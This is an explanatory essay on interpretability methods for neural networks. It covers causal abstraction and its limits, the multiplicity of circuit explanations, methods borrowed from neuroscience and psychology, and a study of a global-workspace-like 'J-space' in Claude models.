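Researchers have described addition in GPT-J both as a bag of simple rules and as the rotation of numbers on circles. One of these accounts may be wrong, or both may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Deciding between these possibilities requires a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Many researchers use *causal abstraction*, which requires interventions on the algorithm and interventions on the network to have matching results.

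### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. A person might do this in two steps:

$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{total} = S + z$$

The network's correct totals don't show whether it takes the same steps. A researcher who thinks it does must first propose where the network keeps $S$, such as a group of neurons $L$. The researcher also needs a map from activations of $L$ to values of $S$. The hypothesis then predicts that changing $S$ in the algorithm and changing $L$ in the network will have the same effect.

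Researchers test the hypothesis with activation patching, making the same swap in the algorithm and the network. Let the target input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, $S$ is 3 for the target and 9 for the source, so putting the source's value into the target's sum gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations of $L$ from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 2, 3. If the network also outputs 12, which is not the correct total for either input, the hypothesis has passed one test. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all. If the outputs match for every pair, both for $L$ and for the part of the network paired with $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

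Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Suppose $L$ actually holds only $x$. After a swap, the network adds the source's $x$ to the target's $y$ and $z$, but the algorithm predicts the source's $x$ and $y$ plus the target's $z$. The two results match only when both inputs have the same $y$, which happens for one pair in ten, so the IIA is 0.1. On a yes-or-no task, a wrong hypothesis would often score around 0.5 by chance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* adds that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but a lower IIA, because it may reach the right answers differently from the algorithm.

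Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a hard kind of natural-language inference, with pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. A model based on BERT got 88% of the pairs right, and an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT model partly matched the algorithm, but the older network did not match it at all.

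Even a perfect match does not show that a network carries out an algorithm's intermediate steps. A network might have three hidden units that copy $x$, $y$ and $z$, and an output that adds all three at once. No unit holds $x + y$. But if a researcher pairs $S$ with the first two units together, copying their values from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run where $z = 3$ gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts, and every other swap works too. An algorithm that adds $y$ and $z$ first passes just as well if its intermediate sum is paired with the last two units. Both algorithms correctly describe what the output depends on, since the first two units affect it only through their sum, and so do the last two. Neither gives the order in which the network adds, because it adds all three numbers at once.

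### When the map does the work

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. To find it, researchers usually train a rotation of activation space so that a few of the new coordinates carry the variable, swap those coordinates between two runs, and rotate back. However, the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, not only rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

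- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large and deep enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. A model with a very large vocabulary can in principle fail the third, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

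The theorem covers only swaps that use values some input produces. For these swaps, it holds because each input produces unique activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. The map can then compute what the algorithm would compute for that input and write the result into the coordinates set aside for $S$. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that no input produced, and the map can translate it back into any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only supplies activations that identify the input and produces the final output.

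Philosophers had already debated a similar problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object goes through the states of every finite computer program under a suitable mapping, so even a rock would count as running any such program. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a mapping must also be right about what the object *would* have done in other states, and that Putnam's mappings fail this requirement. Causal abstraction includes a requirement of this kind because it is a claim about interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

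They also trained such maps. One small network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, the IIA for the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, fell sharply in the third layer. With more flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The fall may only mean that rotations can no longer isolate the two checks, though a researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the network computes them early and then discards them. On networks with random weights, the most flexible map still scored above 80%.

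The other task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and answers with the other one. Sutter and colleagues tried to match it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the ability. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

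It seems to have done so partly by learning particular names, since the IIA was low when the names in the test differed from those used to train the map. Training also doesn't always find a map that exists in theory. For one of the algorithms in the task with pairs, every type of map stayed at about 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

The obvious repair is to limit how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model suggest that this can work. A flexible map with eight layters matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began, so its score can't be used to tell what the model had learned. When the map was a rotation, the score rose roughly along with the model's own ability, which appeared after about 3,000 training steps. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled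 reason to prefer rotations. Some networks store information in forms that a rotation can't isolate, and a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the rotation may also have been learning the task. They recommend simple maps to researchers who have independent reasons to expect simple encoding, while others have to trade accuracy against complexity case by case.

Researchers who use probes never settled the same problem, though Hewitt and Liang's control tasks partly addressed it. A similar control here is to take the IIA that a type of map reaches on an untrained network as a baseline. Only the part of a trained network's score above that baseline is evidence about what training has produced. By this standard, the eight-layer map provides no evidence about the Pythia model, while the rotation provides a good deal.

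### Counting the explanations

Limiting the map does not leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that a computer could list the candidates. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as in the example of odd and even sums. At least two simple formulas give it:

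$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b)$$
$$(a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a)$$

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with the neurons before it, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and search for it in the network. They tested two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

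A single neuron shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Suppose its activation is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "$a$ or $b$", but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes "$a$ and $b$". The activations are the same in both cases, and each additional neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of readings.

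The example also suggests that the total overstates the disagreement. The most natural description of this neuron is that it counts the inputs that are 1, but the experiment allowed only readings with two values. Some of the rival explanations may each capture part of one richer explanation. This can't be true of all of them, since the 85 subnetworks differ in which neurons and connections they use.

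Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had fewer spare neurons, but the decline levelled off after four functions.

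It is harder to tell whether language models have the same problem, because nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. A language model has far more neurons than this network, which might allow more alternative circuits, but it also has to perform far more tasks, which might rule some of them out.

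### When rival explanations matter

Suppose a network computes XOR twice, in separate groups of neurons, and outputs 1 if either group gives 1. Each group is a circuit that reproduces the network's output perfectly by itself, so either one is enough to predict the network's answer. But disabling the ability requires knowing about both, because removing one group doesn't change the output. Each circuit correctly describes one way the answer can arise, but not everything the network depends on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would expose this gap, such as requiring researchers to show why the parts they left out don't matter.

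A dispute over patching arose from a similar difference in aims. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing one direction in activation space can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Defenders of the method replied that people can still use its explanations to predict the effects of interventions and to control the model. Both sides can be right, since someone can steer the model through the dormant pathway even though that pathway would mislead them about why the model behaves as it does without intervention.

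Rival explanations are also harmless if they agree about everything that could happen. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so they use whichever is more convenient. The two formulas for XOR come close to this as long as nobody alters the network, because there are only four possible inputs and the answers are all known. But language models constantly receive new inputs, and rival accounts of how a model adds may predict different mistakes on them. When they do, the difference matters, and further experiments can rule out some of the accounts.

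Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in the networks Méloux and colleagues studied. They also question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

### One algorithm or several levels?

Some correct descriptions differ only in how much detail they give. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that three operations are enough to turn a detailed model into any of its causal abstractions: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging some of a variable's values.

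Their example is bubble sort, a simple program for putting a list in order. It compares each number with the next, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a pass through the list changes nothing. Given 3, 1, 2, it first swaps 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2, which produces 1, 2, 3. A second pass changes nothing, so it stops. The most detailed description of this process includes every comparison. Leaving out the comparisons gives a description of the list after each pass. Merging the passes as well gives a description that only relates the original list to the sorted one.

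All of these descriptions are true of the same program, and which one we need depends on the question. We need the passes to explain why bubble sort is slow when the smallest number is at the end of a long list, because each pass moves that number forward by only one place. The fact that the program sorts is enough to explain why 1 comes first in the result. Too much detail can mislead. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying it pecked because the target was crimson suggests it would have ignored a scarlet one.

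Marr's level of representation and algorithm can therefore contain several descriptions between the task and the individual multiplications, each less detailed than the one below. The least detailed has only an input and an output, and Geiger and colleagues count behavioural methods such as Integrated Gradients as causal abstractions of this kind. On this view, a behavioural explanation and an account of a network's representations can both be correct, and they differ in how many intermediate steps they include.

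A description can still be wrong at its own level of detail. Someone who says that the program sorts by merging shorter sorted lists will predict the wrong intermediate lists. But whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The Clock and the Pizza, the two methods for modular addition, both place numbers on circles and find the position of their sum, so at that level of detail they are the same algorithm. They are different algorithms if the description includes how they combine the positions, and this difference affects the networks' output scores.

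Philosophers call it *multiple realisation* when different underlying states or processes produce the same higher-level one. In the 1960s Putnam used the idea to argue that pain can't be one particular brain state, because an octopus may feel pain with a very different nervous system. If so, psychology could have its own general laws, which hold whatever the underlying biology.

Something similar happens within a single network during training. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that performed parts of the task changed, but the overall procedure stayed much the same, and models of different sizes used similar procedures. In sparse autoencoders, too, the region of activation space that a set of features covers can be more stable than the individual features. Hu and colleagues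 suggest looking for the level at which an explanation stops changing, since explanations may differ between networks at the level of single components but agree at a higher level.

This advice is useful, but a description can be stable because it is vague. "It finds the name of the person who isn't doing the giving" is true of every model that can complete the sentence about Juana and Kristi, because it only restates the task. A stable procedure is informative if it includes intermediate steps that another successful model might not have taken. Someone who wants to edit a particular model also still needs to know which of its heads currently perform the task.

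### What a mechanistic explanation should provide

Philosophers of biology have a well-developed account of mechanisms, which some now apply to AI. In their usual definition, a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon. To explain circulation, for example, one has to say what the heart, valves and vessels each do and how their activities fit together, not just list them.

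Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want explanations of AI systems to describe a system's functional organisation. They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and pick whichever suits a particular user and decision. For example, a bank customer may need only a counterfactual explanation of why the bank refused a loan. But Kästner and Crook argue that applying such methods one by one never explains how the system works as a whole, which people need to understand to anticipate failures on untested inputs.

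One example is CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label naming a gadget on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as the gadget. A saliency map can show that the label mattered, but not why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and suggests that written words will cause errors on other images too.

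Kästner and Crook recommend looking for such an organisation with the methods of the life sciences: breaking an ability into simpler ones, locating the parts responsible, and manipulating them systematically. They accept that this takes much more time and labour. No explanation of a large language model comes close to meeting their standard, since even the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku cover one prompt at a time. Although they write about *the* functional organisation of a system, they don't need to assume that it has only one correct description. They hold that the relevant elements of a system depend on what someone wants to know, which fits the bubble sort example well.

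In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be about the model itself, not a larger system that contains it. It must refer to things that are really in the model, not merely give people a feeling of understanding. It must trace causes step by step from input to output, and an experiment must be able to show that it is wrong. These conditions exclude saliency maps, which have no intermediate steps, but not most of the rival explanations of the XOR networks, which are causal, specific and testable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately discuss how to choose between explanations, by comparing virtues such as simplicity and the ability to unify different findings.

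Hu and colleagues focus more on how researchers get from an experiment to a claim about a mechanism. They set out five principles, each meant to prevent a particular unjustified inference, and also warn that results in general depend on how they are measured. Activation patching, for instance, can give different answers depending on how the researcher alters the input and which score they record.

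The first principle is their advice to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The second, that encoding information is different from using it, also applies to brains. Neuroscientists can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

The third principle is to separate whether a part matters from what it does. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The immediate effect therefore doesn't show that the region produces the song, because silencing it also disturbs other regions that normally receive its signals. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform, then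 predicting what should change and what should stay the same. For example, in the network that adds three numbers, if $L$ holds only the sum of the first two, copying $L$ from 4, 5, 6 should have the same effect as copying it from 4, 5, 9.

According to the fourth principle, knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts depend on one another. When mice have to wait before making a movement, they keep the plan active in an area on both sides of the brain. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have established.

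The last principle is to look for what stays the same across tasks, training runs and models, and then to reconsider whether the original unit was the right one. Hu and colleagues present the principles as questions to return to, and they don't say how complex a map between a network and an algorithm may be. But the last principle does count against some of the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. Those maps matched the algorithm only for the names in their training data, so they don't identify a procedure that the model could apply to other names.

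## What do the methods of cognitive science add?

Hu and colleagues took their principles from neuroscience, and other researchers have also borrowed its experiments. Three papers set out programmes for this. Zhonghao He and colleagues (2024) propose using neuroscientists' methods to study networks at each of Marr's levels. Martina Vilas and colleagues (2024) draw on cognitive neuroscience to describe how researchers should combine findings about a network's parts to explain what it can do. Alexander Ku and colleagues (2025) sort the methods of cognitive science by Marr's levels and suggest how each could apply to language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists also know a lot about how their methods fail, and this knowledge may be as useful as the methods themselves.

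### Comparing patterns of similarity

Similarity analysis can compare systems whose internal states don't match one to one, such as a brain and a transformer. Two people may store the idea of a number in quite different ways, but both can say whether 8 is more like 9 or more like 80, so their similarity judgements can be compared. A researcher measures how similar each pair of items in a set is within one system, then does the same for the other system. If the pairs that are close in one are also close in the other, the two systems organise the items in a similar way.

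In February 2025 Raja Marjieh and colleagues used similarity ratings to study how language models represent numbers. A string such as 911 can be a quantity or a sequence of characters, as in a telephone number. The researchers asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of whole numbers and compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, and the other was edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. As a quantity, 911 is close to 899 and far from 111, but it is three edits from 899 and only one from 111. A combination of the two measures captured the models' ratings, so the models seem to mix the two representations. The researchers also found signs of this mixture in the models' internal vectors. Making the context clearly numerical reduced the influence of edit distance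 but did not remove it.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linking hypothesis" for any assumption that connects a model's outputs or activations to a psychological measure. One such assumption is that distances between activation vectors correspond to people's similarity ratings or response times. These distances depend on which layer the researcher picks, how the tokeniser splits the words, and whether the vector for a category comes from its name or from an average of its members. Any of these choices can change which items are close together, so a good fit under one choice may disappear under another. Marjieh and colleagues avoided some of these choices by prompting models for ratings, although the answers can depend on the prompt's wording.

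Similarity measures also favour whatever a network represents most strongly. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) showed that this can badly distort comparisons, because networks often represent simple features more strongly than complicated ones even when they compute both. Suppose network A has two neurons. The first is 3 for long sentences and −3 for short ones, and the second is 1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones. Network B has only the first neuron and network C only the second. Take four sentences that cover every combination. These are the squared distances between their activations:

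| Pair of sentences | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in length | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Differ only in grammaticality | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Differ in both | 40 | 36 | 4 |

A's distances correlate with B's at more than 0.99 and with C's at −0.41 across the six possible pairs. A researcher who saw only these correlations would conclude that A and C have nothing in common, although they represent grammaticality in exactly the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the calculation from the stored patterns.

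### Localisers and lesions

A functional localiser finds the parts of a brain that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to a matched alternative. Neuroscientists find the language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to 18 language models and identified the units that responded most selectively to sentences. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tests, while ablating random units did not. The identified units also matched recordings from the human language areas better than random units did. Localisers for reasoning and social inference were less consistent, finding specialised units in some models but not in others.

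A localiser can't be more specific than the contrast it uses to select units. For example, sentences differ from lists of made-up words in grammar, meaning and how familiar their tokens are, so the selected units could be responding to any of these.

The lesion half of the experiment has a different weakness, which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated in 2017 on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s with 3,510 transistors, while it ran three video games. Then they removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Calling one of these the Donkey Kong transistor would be a mistake, because each transistor does something very simple that this game happened to need. Jonas and Kording also applied other standard analyses, which found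 plenty of structure in the chip's activity but did not show how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems they already understand. This is easier for networks than for brains. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer so researchers can check whether a method recovers an algorithm they already know.

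Neuropsychologists have long used a stronger kind of lesion study, the *double dissociation*. If damage to one area impairs reading but not arithmetic, the reading test may simply have been harder. A second lesion that impairs arithmetic but not reading rules this out. Psychologists usually take such a pair of results to mean that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

Even a double dissociation can be misleading about how a system is organised. In the 1990s David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged a network they had trained to read words. Lesions in one pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe lesions in another did the reverse. Yet both pathways helped to read both kinds of word. Lesions can also understate a part's importance when the rest of the network compensates for its loss, as in the Hydra effect.

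### Judging a model by human categories

All these methods start from tests and categories that researchers devised for people. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of anthropocentric bias that can follow. The first is to take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, without checking whether something else about the test caused the failure. For example, earlier work had suggested that language models were worse than people at certain deeply nested sentences. Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received training on the task while the models had not, and found that a large model did well when its prompt contained a few examples. The second is to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from people.

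Researchers can also overestimate how much a model resembles people. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can fit the human data from a psychological experiment well overall but fail on the few comparisons the experiment was designed around. They recommend comparing several models, or versions of one model with parts removed, to find out which features are necessary for the resemblance. A single model that behaves like people shows only that such behaviour is possible without whatever that model lacks.

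### Five properties of conscious access

The most ambitious borrowing so far is from a theory of human consciousness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something in the company's Claude models that does the job of a "global workspace". In the theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them, and a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

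"Conscious" needs care here. In 1995 Ned Block distinguished *access consciousness*, which a state has if it is available for reasoning and for directly controlling speech and action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it is like to be in that state. Gurnee and colleagues study only the first and take no position on the second. They list five properties that theories of conscious access commonly attribute to accessible information:

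- People can report it in words.
- They can bring it to mind, hold it there and dismiss it on purpose.
- They reason with it step by step.
- They can use the same piece of information for many different tasks.
- It is a small selection from everything the brain is processing, most of which runs automatically.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for internal states with the first property, reportability, and then tested whether those states had the other four. Because the search method was designed to find reportable states, the states it found were almost certain to be reportable, but they could have lacked the other four properties.

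### The Jacobian lens

To find out what a model is ready to say, one can change an activation slightly and see which words become more likely. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. If $\delta$ is small enough, its effect on the final layer at a position $t'$ is roughly linear:

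$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a *Jacobian*, a table of how quickly each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of the earlier vector.

The Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next. Suppose a certain direction represents soccer. If the prompt asks whether a sport uses a ball, strengthening that direction may make "yes" more likely, and if it asks whether the sport uses a bat, "yes" may become less likely. These effects depend on the question and tend to cancel out over many prompts. But in a wide range of contexts, strengthening the direction makes the model somewhat more likely to say "soccer" sooner or later, and this effect survives averaging. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

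$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

If $W_U$ is the model's last set of weights, which scores the tokens, the product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "soccer" is the direction at layer $\ell$ that, on average, makes the model most inclined to say "soccer" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. To read an activation, they compute

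$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with a small reproduction, compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

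There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so unrestricted sums of them could produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts. The *J-space* at a layer is the set of all points of the form

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and $k$ is the limit. Any activation then has a J-space component, the nearest point in this set, and a remainder. This resembles the sparse sums of a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction comes with a token as its label and the lens can find only concepts that suit single tokens.

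The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. A similarity analysis of the full activations would therefore mostly reflect variance outside the J-space. As Hugging Face points out, the 10% figure does not mean that the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

### Swapping one concept for another

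Gurnee and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" would end up with 1 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", and everything outside the plane of those two vectors would stay the same.

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that did not mention the language. After the swap, it identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when the task was to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, the model's reports and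 inferences matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so reading the activations would not have revealed this difference between them.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model might have continued in Spanish by taking the language directly from the passage. Their experiment on line lengths avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. A model that continues a text with fixed line widths has to keep track of how many characters it has used. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when asked how long a line was, the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after, and when asked for the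 first letter of that number, it switched from "F" to "S". The results resemble blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can point to things they say they can't see.

Other swaps changed the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8. Replacing its representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first, and not if the swap changes the answer directly because "spider" contains a trace of "8".

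The J-space component also had a far larger effect than its size would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

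A test of the fourth property gave weaker results. If the J-space holds "France" in a form that any later process can use, one swap should change the answers to questions about its capital, language and continent. Replacing France with China did this. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. They failed mostly where the lens had barely detected the original concept, especially with numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in directions that don't line up with the tokens.

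The model also had some control over what appeared in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instructions at all. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, after an experiment in which people tried not to think of a white bear.

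### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks while removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable and finding answers in a passage. On questions with several steps, the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions and sonnets. The ablation harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less if the model could write out its working, perhaps because the written text then held the intermediate results.

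Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model could still do well as more automatic and those it did worse on as more flexible. That fits the theory, but most of the tasks in the first group also require the model only to choose among given answers or copy one from a text, while most of the others require it to produce its own words. The J-lens vectors are directions for words, so removing them might hurt production more than choice even if the model had no workspace. Sparing the most likely next tokens only partly addresses this problem. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if the model can do it without the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that removing the J-space leaves automatic tasks intact. The swaps are better evidence because they compare tasks that depend on the same information.

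In their commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe a further ablation that has the form of a double dissociation. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it at early layers left naming almost intact, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. So the late layers were needed for naming and the early ones for avoiding. But the two tasks aren't independent, because anything that makes the model less likely to say "France" also helps it avoid the word. The result is therefore weaker evidence for two mechanisms than a pair of lesions affecting unrelated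 abilities would be.

### Is it a workspace?

Neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the theory of how the brain implements a workspace, together with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Anthropic invited them to comment, and their questions led to new experiments before publication. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because a division like the one in their theory arose through training without anyone designing it. They think the J-space clearly makes information available to many processes, and they see early signs that the model monitors itself, as when "damn" appears in the lens after the model fails to suppress a thought. They also name several differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

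The first concerns *ignition*. When a picture is barely visible, people either see it or they don't, and activity across much of the brain jumps to one state or the other. Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the J-space in the same all-or-none way. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two names and $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with $\alpha$. From a little over a third of the way up the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is about where readable content begins to appear in the lens. But the full activations switched abruptly too, only somewhat less quickly than the J-space, so the change may come from the network's general tendency to settle on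 one reading of its input. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.

The J-space also looked too large, with about 25 J-lens vectors typically active at once, compared with usual estimates of three or four items for human working memory. Many of those vectors stand for aspects of one idea, so there must be fewer separate ideas than vectors. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 words appeared in the lens after the model had read only the first few. The model seems to have been representing the category through the words for its members.

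A deeper difference is that the brain is recurrent. It sustains the contents of its workspace by sending signals round in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers may partly stand in for successive moments, and that the model forms a loop of sorts by reading its own output. But unlike a resting brain, the model has no activity without input.

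They proposed using tests that researchers give to people and animals whose awareness is in doubt. In one, trace conditioning, an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another that follows after a gap. Their theory holds that this learning requires conscious access. A version for language models would use lists in which the first word determines the last, and would vary the number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when there was a gap but not when the two words were adjacent. Whether or not one accepts the word "conscious", the theory suggested an experiment that interpretability researchers would probably not have thought of.

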